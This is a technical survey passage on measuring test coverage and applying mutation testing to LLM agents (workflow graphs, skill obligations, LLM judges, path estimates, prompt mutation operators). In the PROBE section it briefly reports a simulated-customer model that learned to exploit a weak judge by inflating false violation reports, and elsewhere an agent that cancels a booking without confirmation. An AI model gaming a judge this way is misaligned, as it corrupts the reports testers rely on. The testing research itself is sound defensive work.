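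FLARE found 56 non-crash failures, while LLM-Fuzzer found none. This is weak evidence for the coverage criterion, because FLARE has language models check the traces for faults and LLM-Fuzzer could detect only crashes. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in FLARE, coverage of behaviours within agents fell from 91.4% to 81.6%, but non-crash failures rose to 67. Scores that rely on a model to write the list and match the traces are comparable only if the model stays the same.

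*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that builds a workflow graph without access to the agent's code. AgentEval holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations with the agent, and a language model labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation". Each activity becomes a node, and two activities are linked if one directly followed the other. For a different airline agent, one such graph had 46 activities and 54 links.

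AgentEval then writes tests that disturb the conversation at the nodes, for example by asking for a reservation's details before saying which reservation. In one test, a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking and withdrew the request in the next message, but the agent had already cancelled the booking without asking for confirmation. The declared graph would not list asking for confirmation as an obligation, because it is neither a tool nor a handoff.

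With up to 50 of these tests for each of four agents, AgentEval covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries, the points where an agent should check something before continuing. When the model received the graph only as a written summary, it covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer. AgentEval's advantage over a model that had only the conversations ranged from 9.6 boundaries for the airline agent to 0.6 for the telecom agent, a difference far smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

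These figures are counts, not percentages, because nobody has a complete list of an agent's boundaries. A graph built from conversations contains only the activities that the exploration reached, so even tests that cover every node could miss a whole service that the agent offers. A declared graph also includes agents and tools that no conversation has reached. *EDGE* (2026) therefore uses the agent's graph configuration as the specification and simulates conversations along its intended routes.

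## Can coverage be measured over instructions written in prose?

A workflow graph lists agents, tools and handoffs, but it leaves out most of the instructions developers give an agent. These are usually prose in system prompts, company policies and *skills*. A skill is a reusable instruction file for one kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets.

A tester can measure coverage over prose instructions by rewriting each one as a condition and a required action. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) did this for 202 skills and found that a benchmark run covered 39% to 46% of the instructions on average. The method is good at finding instructions that no test has reached, but the percentage is less reliable because it depends on how people split the text and how a language model reads the traces.

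### From a sentence to an obligation

Tan and colleagues write every obligation in the form "When (condition), the agent shall (observable behaviour)", which they adapted from a standard way of writing software requirements.

One spreadsheet skill tells agents to use Excel formulas and not to work out values in Python and paste in the results. As an obligation, this becomes "When the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall calculate them with Excel formulas." Each run then gets one of three labels:

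| What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|
| Renames a column and adds no calculated values | Not covered |
| Writes `=SUM(B2:B13)` in the cell for the total | Covered, passed |
| Adds up the column in Python and writes 4310 in the cell | Covered, failed |

An instruction counts as covered even if the agent violates it, because the test put the agent in the situation the instruction addresses. Loading the skill or discussing the instruction is not enough.

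The list includes only text that calls for observable behaviour, such as workflow steps, prohibitions, scripts to use and properties of the finished file. It excludes version numbers and explanations of why someone wrote the skill.

### How much of a skill does a run cover?

To build the list, annotators extracted obligations from a few skills by hand. A language model used these as examples to propose obligations for the rest. Human auditors then removed duplicates, split compound instructions and corrected conditions. The result was 4,283 obligations, about 21 per skill.

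The skills come from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks that measures whether skills help agents. Tan and colleagues ran every task three times with each of five combinations of harness and model. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, labelled the obligations in each trace as the judge. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up experiment, described below.

| Harness and model | Tasks completed | Instructions covered | Failed tasks recovered |
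|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.26% | 43.60% | 30.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.87% | 38.66% | 18.1% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.23% | 45.51% | 15.8% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.55% | 41.64% | 8.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.95% | 43.73% | 7.0% |

Among these combinations, those that completed more tasks did not tend to have higher coverage. Within each combination, successful runs covered more instructions than failed runs, by 10 percentage points on average. Even in successful runs, the judge found that agents followed only 73.3% of the instructions that applied.

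The coverage figures are averages over single runs. Coverage normally counts an obligation as met if at least one test meets it, but here an instruction that applied in one of a task's three runs counts as one-third covered. Combining the three runs could not lower the score, so "less than half" describes an average run, and the benchmark as a whole may cover more.

Tan and colleagues report coverage of 50% to 61% for successful runs and 42% to 48% for failed ones. Claude Code's overall figure of 38.66% is below both ranges, with no explanation. This is impossible if both sets of figures include the same runs with the same weights.

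### Did emphasising the broken instructions help?

A task can fail because the skill is missing something or because the agent ignored what the skill says. Tan and colleagues looked for the second cause. For each failed task, a judge identified violated instructions that had plausibly contributed to the failure. A language model then rewrote the skill to make those instructions more prominent, for example by turning them into a checklist, without adding new advice. In one case, an agent had tried to read a PDF's metadata without first opening the file as the skill described, so the new version spelled out that step.

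They ran each task three times with the rewritten skill, and an average of 16.0% of the previously failed tasks succeeded. But they don't report rerunning the failed tasks with the original skill, and some would have succeeded by chance in such a rerun.

Suppose an agent always completes 40 of 100 tasks, never completes another 40, and completes each of the remaining 20 half the time. About 50 tasks will fail in the first run, including 10 of the unreliable ones. If the tester reruns those 50 without changing anything, about five will succeed, which looks like a recovery rate of 10%.

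Running the rewritten skill three times makes the 16.0% more precise but doesn't show how much of it is due to chance. Tan and colleagues had already run every task three times with the original skills, so they could have counted how often a task that failed in one run succeeded in another. They acknowledge that chance is the main threat to this result and call their conclusion "diagnostic, not causal".

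### The score depends on the wording

Two people can split the same paragraph of instructions into different obligations, whereas a parser finds the same branches in a program every time. One skill for technical drawings tells the agent to list the drawing's layers before extracting any shapes, and to include the number and types of objects in each layer. Tan and colleagues treat this as one obligation, but it could be three. If the skill had only one other instruction, and tests covered everything except that one, coverage would be 1 of 2 (50%) with the first split and 3 of 4 (75%) with the second.

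The wording of the condition matters too. The shop's rule about large refunds could become either of these obligations:

- When a customer requests a refund of more than 100 dollars that no manager has approved, the agent shall refuse it.
- When a customer requests a refund, the agent shall not pay more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval.

The two versions express the same policy, but a request for 50 dollars covers the second and passes, even though the agent had no opportunity to break the rule. The first version is better for testing because its condition describes when a violation could occur. Neither version requires a test at exactly 100 dollars.

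Some policies are too vague to split reliably into rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system that turns policy documents into machine-readable rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language may produce incomplete or incorrect rules. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, gives the example of a request for "top customers". Without guidance, a model might write one test that requires the agent to ask what "top" means and another that requires it to answer immediately, and no agent could pass both.

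### When the judge is wrong

Tan and colleagues checked their judge on 359 pairs of an obligation and a trace, all from Codex with GPT-5.5. Two people agreed on 98.05% of the pairs about whether the obligation was covered. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 88.58% of the pairs for coverage and 81.89% for all three labels. They differed on coverage in 41 pairs and on whether the agent had followed the instruction in another 24.

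If all 41 errors went in the same direction, they would shift coverage by about 11 percentage points, but errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The highest and lowest coverage in the table are only 7 points apart, so the ranking could change if the judge made different kinds of errors on different agents' traces.

A judge can also be much less accurate. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play customers of a flight-booking agent and look for violations of 20 policies. Ordinary code checked 16 of the policies and a language model judged the other four. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of the judged cases and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the judge matched them in only 39.6%. One rule required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, and every violation of it that the judge reported was a false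 alarm.

One version of the customer model learned to exploit this weakness. During training, its reported violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, but a check written in code confirmed none of them.

Mishra and colleagues define coverage as the share of policies that the agent violates at least once. When they replaced the judge with code, the best result fell from 12 policies (60%) to 11 (55%). The fall was small because most policies had never depended on the judge, and a policy needs only one real violation to count as covered.

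A policy may be uncovered because the agent obeys it or because no test reached it, as with the forbidden tool calls in the workflow study. In one set of 50 conversations, the agent searched for flights 461 times but made only three bookings, and many of the booking rules therefore never applied. Skill coverage avoids this ambiguity by counting an instruction as covered whether the agent follows it or breaks it.

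Judges can also give different answers about the same output. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends repeating the judgement and combining the results. Repetition reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Mishra and colleagues at first checked only whether their judge agreed with itself, and discovered the problem only with human labels.

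In some systems, the tester doesn't need a judge. Rehan requires the agent to end each turn by calling a tool that records its decision in fixed fields. Ordinary code can then check the decision and the preceding tool calls.

### Instructions that apply together

A test suite can cover every instruction separately and still miss failures that occur when two apply at once. Twenty instructions form 190 pairs, and far more combinations of three or four.

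*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) generates tests that combine policies. A language model extracts the policies from a prompt, rates the difficulty of each, and scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely both are to come up in the same conversation. These scores weight the links between policies in a *policy graph*. The tool starts at a random policy and moves from one to the next, favouring likely pairs, until the total difficulty reaches a target.

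In one resulting test, a customer asks to change her address and then asks about her husband's recent order, saying she has permission to see it. The agent has to verify her identity for the first request and refuse the second. Afterwards, a model lists the policies the conversation tested and those the agent broke. Levi and Kadar report success rates by difficulty and type of policy but don't calculate what share of the policies or pairs the tests covered.

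Scoring instructions individually can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns skills into 842 tasks with separate checks on the finished work and on the steps the agent took. Eight agents passed 70.0% to 85.7% of the individual checks, but they passed every check in only 12.6% to 40.9% of the tasks.

This gap doesn't prove that the instructions interfere with one another. If a task has ten independent checks and the agent has an 85% chance of passing each, it will pass all ten only about 20% of the time. An advantage of the all-or-nothing score is that it doesn't change when one check is split into several equivalent parts.

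### Other lists for the same prompt

Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, say that prompts lack a notion of coverage like that for programs. Their tool extracts rules about the output from the prompt and generates tests for each one. For a prompt that labels parts of speech, one rule is to return only the tag. The tool also writes the opposite rule, to return the tag with its full name, and generates tests from it. Tests based on opposite rules led all four models tested to break the prompt's instructions more often.

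This guarantees a test for every rule on the list, but the list may be wrong. A model checked the rules and found that 89% on average were in the prompt. To look for missing rules, Sharma and colleagues built a second prompt from a description of the task and the extracted rules, then compared how often the two prompts led to violations. The similarity score was an encouraging 96.8%, although two prompts can fail equally often in different ways. The tool also doesn't support conversations, so it can't be used on most agents.

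Rehan asks developers to write a decision tree as part of the specification, so the developers decide how to split the policy. A language model writes a test for each endpoint of the tree, then adds paraphrases and pairs of inputs that differ in only one condition, similar to the pairs MC/DC requires for code. A later step alters the agent's prompt and checks whether any test fails.

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, use the requirement sentences in a prompt as the list, but for testing code that a model has generated from the prompt. They measure how surprising a test is to a language model, then make the model pay more attention to one sentence and measure again. The test T covers sentence Rᵢ if

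H(T | R, with Rᵢ emphasised) − H(T | R) < τ

where H is the model's surprise, R is the full set of requirements and τ is a threshold of zero or slightly below.

One of the paper's examples asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m and returns −1 if n is greater than m. If the generated code leaves out the −1 case, tests with n below m can still run every line, but prompt coverage shows that no test covers the sentence about −1.

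For an agent, however, this kind of coverage would show only that a test resembles an instruction. A customer message about a large refund may closely match the refund policy, but the agent might ask for an order number and never decide whether to grant the refund.

The table compares what each method counts.

| Method | Items on the list | When an item counts |
|---|---|---|
| Skill coverage | Instructions with a condition | The condition occurs in a run |
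| PROBE | Policies | The agent violates the policy |
| PromptPex | Output rules and their opposites | The tool generates a test for the rule |
| TDAD | Endpoints of a decision tree | The suite has a test for the endpoint |
| Prompt Coverage Adequacy | Requirement sentences | Emphasising the sentence makes a test less surprising |

A score of 60% would mean something different in each row, so teams can't compare scores from different methods. Most teams would also have to build the measurement themselves. Dobslaw and colleagues examined six popular open-source tools for testing applications built on language models, and none measured coverage or adequacy.

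## What does coverage mean when each run can take a different path?

A workflow test covers a handoff if one trace contains it, but an agent may hand a customer to the refund specialist in one run and answer the customer's question itself in the next. The same tests can therefore produce different coverage scores.

Because each run can take a different path, coverage is a random quantity that depends on the number of runs. If the obligations are a fixed list, such as handoffs, testers can repeat the tests and report how often each one occurred. Coverage of whole paths is harder to measure because nobody knows how many paths exist, and the usual way of estimating the total is unreliable with only a few dozen runs.

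### How many times is enough?

Suppose a test triggers a handoff with probability 0.3. One run covers it 30% of the time, and ten independent runs cover it at least once about 97% of the time, because 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. If one run of a test suite covers obligation i with probability pᵢ, the average coverage after n runs is

E[coverage] = (1 / |O|) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where O is the list of obligations. The table applies this to an invented workflow with four handoffs.

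| Handoff | Covered after 1 run | After 10 runs | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To refunds | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| To seat booking | 30% | 97% | over 99% |
| To complaints | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| To fraud checks | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average coverage | 32% | 62% | 91% |

A coverage score means little without the number of runs, because two teams could report 62% and 91% for the same tests and the same agent if one ran the tests more times than the other.

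Reaching its target once also doesn't make a test dependable. In the workflow study, the search for a test message stopped at the first trace with the right evidence, so a saved message may trigger its handoff only occasionally when rerun.

A stated probability is more useful for a test that developers rerun after every change. A team might require each test to trigger its handoff in at least 80% of runs, so that a sudden drop indicates a change in the agent. The team could also run the suite enough times to have a 95% chance of covering each obligation. That takes 9 runs for a handoff with a probability of 0.3 per run and 299 runs for one with a probability of 0.01.

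Judging whether the agent handles a path correctly requires observing that path many times. If an agent mishandles half of its refund handoffs, a single observed handoff will still be correct half the time. Ten correct handoffs out of ten rule out failure rates above 26% with 95% confidence. Ruling out failure rates above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 correct handoffs in a row, or about 1,000 runs if the handoff occurs in 30% of them.

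An overall pass rate can hide a path that always fails. *AgentAssay*, Varun Pratap Bhardwaj's framework for detecting whether an agent has got worse, passes a test scenario if the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent takes an unusual path in 3 of 100 runs and fails each time, but succeeds in the other 97. The lower bound is about 91.5%, so the scenario passes with a threshold of 90%. The path also counts as covered. A separate pass rate for each path would reveal the problem.

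### How fast paths multiply

Before language models were in wide use, researchers had shown how quickly an agent's possible paths multiply. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) counted the paths through belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, where each goal has several plans that could achieve it and each plan can set further goals.

An agent might have a goal with two plans, each consisting of one action. If the agent gives up after a failure, there are two successful paths, one for each plan. If it can try the other plan instead, there are four, because either plan can fail before the other succeeds. The next table adds levels of goals, where every goal has two plans and every plan above the lowest level has two subgoals.

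| Levels of goals | Successful paths without recovery | Successful paths with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

The program in the bottom row has 62 actions, while an ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths. Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a business application at Daimler with 57 goals. Even if each of its plans contained only one action, the application would have 294,912 successful paths without recovery and about 966 billion with recovery.

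They concluded that covering every path through a whole BDI system is infeasible. But in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, Winikoff (2016) calculated that 78 tests are enough to cover every branch of the 62-action program. He cautions that branch coverage is usually considered a minimum, and that an agent's earlier actions can affect how a later plan turns out. The large path counts are therefore a good reason not to require every path, but they don't show that a smaller set of tests is useless.

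Random testing rarely reaches the paths on which recovery fails. For a larger program with three levels of goals, Winikoff and Cranefield assumed that each action fails 5% of the time. Recovery reduced the whole program's chance of failing from 72% to 0.81%, but greatly increased the number of paths that end in failure.

An LLM agent can take even more paths because it doesn't need a programmer to write its plans. With five tools and between one and ten calls, there are 12,207,030 possible tool sequences, without counting the different arguments for each call. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that small variations also accumulate, because each output becomes part of the next input. If an agent makes its usual choice 90% of the time at each of ten steps, only 35% of runs follow the usual path at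 every step.

### AgentAssay's five measures

AgentAssay measures coverage in five ways, using all the traces from repeated runs.

| What it covers | Score |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called / tools available |
| Paths | Different paths seen / estimated number of paths |
| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of different states seen and λ is a constant |
| Parameter boundaries | Boundaries tested / boundaries listed |
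| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support |

A path here is the sequence of actions and tools in a trace, without the arguments. A $50 refund and a $5,000 refund can therefore follow the same path.

Boundary coverage partly makes up for this by requiring values at or near the limits of each tool's parameters. But if the refund tool accepts anything from 1 to 10,000 dollars, boundary coverage only requires tests at or near those two amounts. It doesn't require a test at the shop's 100-dollar limit, because that limit is in the agent's instructions, not the tool's parameters.

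AgentAssay combines the five scores by multiplying them and taking the fifth root. A suite that gets full marks on four measures but tries only one of four supported models scores 76%, whereas an ordinary average would give 85%. This penalises a serious gap in one area, but a developer can learn much more about what to test next from the five separate scores.

### Estimating the paths nobody has seen

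If an agent has an explicit workflow graph, AgentAssay can count all the paths up to a maximum length. This gives an upper limit, since the agent may never take some of them. Otherwise it uses *Chao1*, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

where d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The idea is that rare paths indicate how many others the tests have missed, while common paths say almost nothing about this.

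Suppose 40 runs follow 12 different paths, six of them seen once and two seen twice. The estimated total is 12 + 36/4 = 21 paths, so estimated path coverage is 12/21, or 57%. The table shows how one more run could change these figures. Its last column gives another estimate, explained below.

| Result of run 41 | Paths seen | Estimated paths | Path coverage | Chance that the next path is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
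| Before the run | 12 | 21 | 57% | 15% |
| A new path | 13 | 25.25 | 51% | 17% |
| A path seen once before | 12 | 16.2 | 74% | 12% |
| A path seen twice before | 12 | 30 | 40% | 15% |
| A more common path | 12 | 21 | 57% | 15% |

Finding a new path lowers estimated coverage from 57% to 51%, even though the tests have now covered more paths. This is somewhat reasonable, because a new path suggests that more remain. The fall to 40% is harder to justify, because that run only repeated a path already seen. It happens because f₂ drops from 2 to 1, which doubles the estimated number of unseen paths.

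AgentAssay acknowledges that path coverage can fall temporarily, but its proof that stored traces give a lower bound on achievable coverage assumes that coverage never falls. AgentAssay also sends a release to manual review if overall coverage is below a set minimum, so a team just above the minimum has a reason to stop testing, because more tests could push coverage below it.

Chao1 is also a lower bound on the number of paths, so it tends to make coverage look better than it is. To see why, let λᵢ be the average number of times that path i appears in a set of runs. The expected numbers of paths seen zero, one and two times are approximately

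- f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ)
- f₁ = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ)
- f₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ² e^(−λᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂). The two sides are equal only if all paths are equally likely, which is rare for an agent. If the agent in the example had 40 paths, its true coverage before run 41 would be 30%, not 57%.

The formula divides by zero if no path has appeared exactly twice. A standard correction replaces the second term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. But if every run takes a different path, as can easily happen with long tasks, the corrected coverage after n runs is 2/(n + 1), which is 18% after 10 runs and 2% after 100, whatever the tests contain.

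### What works in fuzzing may not work for agents

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these species estimates to *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. It treated each input as a captured animal and each program path as a species.

In one experiment, Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them seen once and 70 seen twice. From these counts, Chao1 put coverage at 77.6%, which suggested that it was worth continuing. After 24 hours the estimate was about 98%, and Böhme suggests that a tester could reasonably stop there.

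The early estimates were too high at 12 hours and too low at 24. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408. The 24-hour figures imply only about 5,200, fewer than the fuzzer later found. A likely reason is that Chao1 assumes the chance of taking each path stays about the same. This fuzzer creates new inputs from earlier ones that found new paths, so those chances change as it runs.

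Agent tests can break the same assumption. A tool may keep rewriting messages to reach uncovered handoffs, or a provider may update the model between runs. An agent with memory can change even if nobody edits it, so Richard and colleagues say it is not the same test subject from one week to the next. The estimate is more credible for repeated runs with a fixed set of messages, a fixed model and a fresh memory each time. Even then, it includes only the paths those messages can trigger. If no message asks for a refund, more runs won't help estimate the number of refund paths.

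Böhme also uses the *Good-Turing estimate*, which doesn't require the total number of paths. It estimates the probability that the next run will take a new path as f₁/n, where n is the number of runs. In the example above, it was 6/40, or 15%, and one more run changed it by at most three percentage points. This estimate is better for deciding whether to continue testing, but it doesn't measure path coverage. Here about 85% of future runs would follow paths already seen, even though the tests may have found only 57% of all paths.

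*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also shows that, if testing has found no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. This bound is more convincing for a fuzzer than for an agent because a fuzzer can run many more inputs. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n for n runs, which allows a typical error of up to 16 percentage points with 40 runs but less than 0.01 points with 125 million.

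Suppose 40 runs without a failure follow only two paths, 20 times each. No path has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of an error is zero. But an agent that fails in 5% of runs has a 13% chance of completing 40 runs without a failure. AgentAssay puts the cost of one complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so collecting millions of runs would be too expensive.

### Grouping similar states

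Testers can shorten the list of obligations by treating similar situations as the same. AgentAssay describes a state by the agent's place in the workflow, the values of its variables and a hash of the recent conversation. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing one word usually changes it. Almost every state would therefore be new, so AgentAssay groups them into fewer abstract states.

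The choice of groups determines what the tests can miss. If a refund agent's state is only the last tool it called, paying an approved refund and paying an unapproved one count as the same state. A more useful state might record whether the agent has looked up the order, whether a manager has approved the refund, whether the amount is over $100 and whether the agent has sent the money. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 states.

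In five of the 16 states, the agent has broken the shop's rules by sending money without looking up the order or by paying a large refund without approval. Tests should try to provoke these states, but reaching one is a failure and shouldn't raise the coverage score. The other 11 are few enough for a developer to read and check.

AgentAssay calculates coverage as 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of abstract states seen and λ is the number testers expect for that kind of agent. With 50 states seen, coverage is 92% if λ is 20, 63% if it is 50 and 39% if it is 100. A suite that reaches exactly the expected number always scores 63%, so one that reached all 11 permitted refund states would score 63% with λ set to 11. Scoring 95% would take about three times the expected number. Because the formula doesn't divide by the number of possible states, its percentages are not the share of those states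 that the tests reached. They can still show whether tests reach more states than before, provided that λ and the grouping of states stay the same.

### Covering combinations instead of paths

*Combinatorial coverage* avoids an unknown total by listing the conditions a tester can control. The tester chooses a few values for each condition, and the tests must include every combination of values for every pair of conditions, or for every set of three in a stricter version.

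A refund test could vary these four conditions:

- The amount is below, exactly or above 100 dollars.
- A manager has or hasn't approved the refund.
- The order is new, delivered or already refunded.
- The payment tool succeeds, returns an error or times out.

There are 54 full combinations but only 45 pairs of values, and nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair. The difference grows quickly with more conditions. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs.

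The tester sets these conditions with mocks and prepared data, so this coverage doesn't vary between runs, and adding a test never lowers it. Repeated runs can then measure how often the agent fails under each combination. Richard and colleagues argue that testers don't need to list every behaviour, but they must limit or divide up the possibilities well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Combinatorial coverage does this for the inputs, although the result depends on whether the tester chooses the right conditions.

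Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that needs three at once. An agent might correctly refuse large unapproved refunds but pay one while trying to recover from a timeout. The amount, approval and payment result have 18 combinations, and nine tests can include at most half of them.

Testers can apply the same idea to the agent's behaviour by counting pairs of consecutive tool calls. With five tools, there are only 25 possible pairs, compared with more than 12 million possible sequences of up to ten calls. However, the agent determines which pairs occur, so this score again depends on the number of runs.

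## Which faults can be injected into prompts, tools, context and models?

Mutation testing, unlike coverage, can show whether an agent's tests would detect a broken component. A team that uses a hosted model can't edit its weights, but it can inject faults by changing the prompts, the tools, the context or the choice of model.

Such changes are easy to make but harder to interpret than changes to code. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a small edit to a prompt is a fault, so a surviving mutant may mean that the tests are weak or that the agent is robust to rewording.

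### AgentAssay's twelve operators

*AgentAssay* defines twelve mutation operators in four classes. The table applies each one to the shop's refund agent.

| Class | Operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym | "Summarise the complaint" becomes "Condense the complaint" |
| Prompt | Reorder instructions | "Look up the order" moves below "Send the refund" |
| Prompt | Add noise | A paragraph about the shop's history appears among the rules |
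| Prompt | Drop an instruction | "Ask for confirmation before refunding" disappears |
| Tool | Remove a tool | The agent can no longer look up orders |
| Tool | Reorder the tools | The refund tool moves to the top of the list |
| Tool | Add misleading information | "Sends a refund" becomes "Checks whether a refund is possible" |
| Model | Swap the model | A similar model from another company replaces the current one |
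| Model | Downgrade the model | An older or smaller version replaces the current one |
| Context | Truncate the context | The model receives only half of the conversation |
| Context | Add noise | An irrelevant shipping policy appears among the retrieved documents |
| Context | Reorder the context | The retrieved documents arrive in a different order |

Some of these mutants could be dangerous. The misleading tool description might cause the agent to send money while trying to check whether the customer qualifies for a refund.

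The classes don't quite match AgentAssay's own definition of an agent as a prompt, tools, a model and orchestration logic (the code that controls the steps). None of its operators change the orchestration logic, though the fourteen workflow operators of Kahani and Bagherzadeh partly fill this gap. The context operators change the agent's input rather than the agent itself. They make sense as mutations if they imitate a fault in the system, such as harness code that cuts off long conversations.

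AgentAssay used 750 runs for mutation analysis but reports only their token counts, costs and response times, not mutation scores. The operators are therefore a proposal, with no evidence yet about which ones are useful.

### Tools for mutating prompts

Two open-source tools mutate prompts to evaluate test suites. *llm-mutation* has six operators that edit the prompt by fixed rules, without a language model. Three delete a prohibition, a requirement or a conditional rule. The other three widen a restriction, narrow a permission or swap a style word, such as "concise" for "comprehensive".

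In one example, the tool deletes an instruction to send pricing questions to the sales team, and the tests still pass. It then suggests a new test in which a customer asks what the enterprise plan costs. A surviving mutant like this is much more useful than a neural network mutant with a different activation function, because the tester can tell from the deleted sentence what to ask.

*muteval* has 22 operators, which also cover retrieved documents, tool results and the model. One weakens numerical limits and could raise the refund agent's 100-dollar limit. Another reverses negations, changing "say you don't know" to "say you do know". The tool does not delete a placeholder for the customer's message, because almost any test would fail without the message, so the kill would reveal nothing about the tests.

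### Mutating the examples in a prompt

Prompts often include worked examples. A shop could show its model 20 customer messages, each labelled "refund" or "complaint", and ask it to label the next one. The model learns the task from these examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

*MILE* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2024), an early attempt to mutate prompts that contain examples, defined six operators. Each operator was used to make 20 mutants of each 20-example prompt, or 120 mutants per prompt. As in DeepMutation, a mutant counted as killed if the model got even one question wrong that it had answered correctly with the original prompt.

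| Operator | Share of tests that killed at least one of its mutants |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the examples | 58.8% |
| Give an example the wrong label | 52.4% |
| Replace a label with a meaningless symbol | 35.8% |
| Repeat an example | 25.3% |
| Replace an example with one from another task | 23.1% |
| Cut an example's text in half | 13.2% |

Test sets balanced across the possible answers killed 67.6% of the mutants on average, compared with 44.2% for sets drawn mostly from one answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that the mutation score reflects the quality of the tests, though balance is only one aspect of quality.

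Shuffling, in the top row, leaves every example correct, yet more tests killed its mutants than killed those from the operator that introduced wrong labels. These kills show that the models were sensitive to the order of the examples, but they are weak evidence that the tests can detect faults, because the shuffled prompts contained no mistakes. The models were small and from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

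### When should a mutant survive?

A developer can work out exactly which inputs are affected by replacing `>` with `>=` in code. The effect of replacing "summarise" with "condense" in a prompt depends on the model. The summaries might stay the same, get shorter without losing anything important, or start leaving out important details such as order numbers.

Tests should normally fail after a tester deletes "ask for confirmation before refunding" and pass after the tester replaces "summarise" with "condense". To interpret any other result, the tester also has to look at what the agent did.

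| Edit | What the agent does | Tests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the confirmation rule | Refunds without asking | Fail | The tests detect the missing rule |
| Delete the confirmation rule | Refunds without asking | Pass | The tests need another check |
| Delete the confirmation rule | Still asks | Pass | Something else makes the agent ask |
| Delete the confirmation rule | Never receives a refund request | Pass | The tests need another input |
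| Replace "summarise" | Writes equally good summaries | Pass | Both the agent and the tests tolerate the edit |
| Replace "summarise" | Writes equally good summaries | Fail | The tests depend on exact wording |
| Replace "summarise" | Leaves out order numbers | Fail | The agent is too sensitive to wording |

An agent may still ask for confirmation because the model does so by default or because another sentence requires it. tianpan.co's *Prompt Mutation Testing* (2026), a developer's blog post, recommends mutation to find instructions that have no effect. These might make up a third of a prompt that has grown over months, though the post's figure is a guess. Deleting them is risky, since an instruction that makes no difference in the tests may still matter for an unusual customer or a different model.

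An edit can even be an improvement. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) made the descriptions of programming tasks less precise, kept the tests the same, and found that the generated code was sometimes more correct. Such a mutant differs from the original, but failing because of that difference doesn't make a test suite better.

Worse tests can therefore get a higher score than better ones when a single mutation score is used. Suppose a tester makes ten mutants, six by deleting important rules and four by swapping in harmless synonyms. Tests that check the agent's actions might kill the six deletions and score 60%. Tests that compare each reply word for word with a saved answer could kill all ten and score 100%, but they would also fail after any harmless edit.

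AgentAssay says that a well-designed agent should tolerate synonyms and reordering but respond to a missing instruction. But its score counts every kill as a success. The score excludes equivalent mutants, defined as those whose outputs have exactly the same distribution as the original's. A harmless synonym may slightly change the wording of the replies, and the mutant would then not be excluded.

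muteval avoids this problem by reporting paraphrases and swapped instructions separately and leaving them out of the score. It also gives a second score that excludes mutants whose output didn't change. In one example, the tests killed 7 of 21 mutants, or 33%. Eleven of the others produced the same output as the original, and without them the score was 7 of 10, or 70%.

However, the higher score can hide missing tests. If no test asks for a refund, deleting the confirmation rule doesn't change the output, so the second score excludes the mutant. Instruction coverage would show that the rule is untested.

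### Three practices called mutation

Papers on agent testing use "mutation" and similar words for three practices with different goals.

| Practice | What the tester changes | What the result is meant to judge | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | The system | The tests | The tests fail |
| Robustness and metamorphic testing | The input | The system | The answer stays the same or changes as expected |
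| Run-time fault injection | A tool's response during a run | The system's recovery | The agent recovers or reports the problem |

*Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between outputs. For example, an agent should make the same decision when a customer asks for the same refund in two different ways. A tester can check this without knowing the correct decision, which is useful when there is no clear oracle. However, the agent also passes if it makes the same mistake twice.

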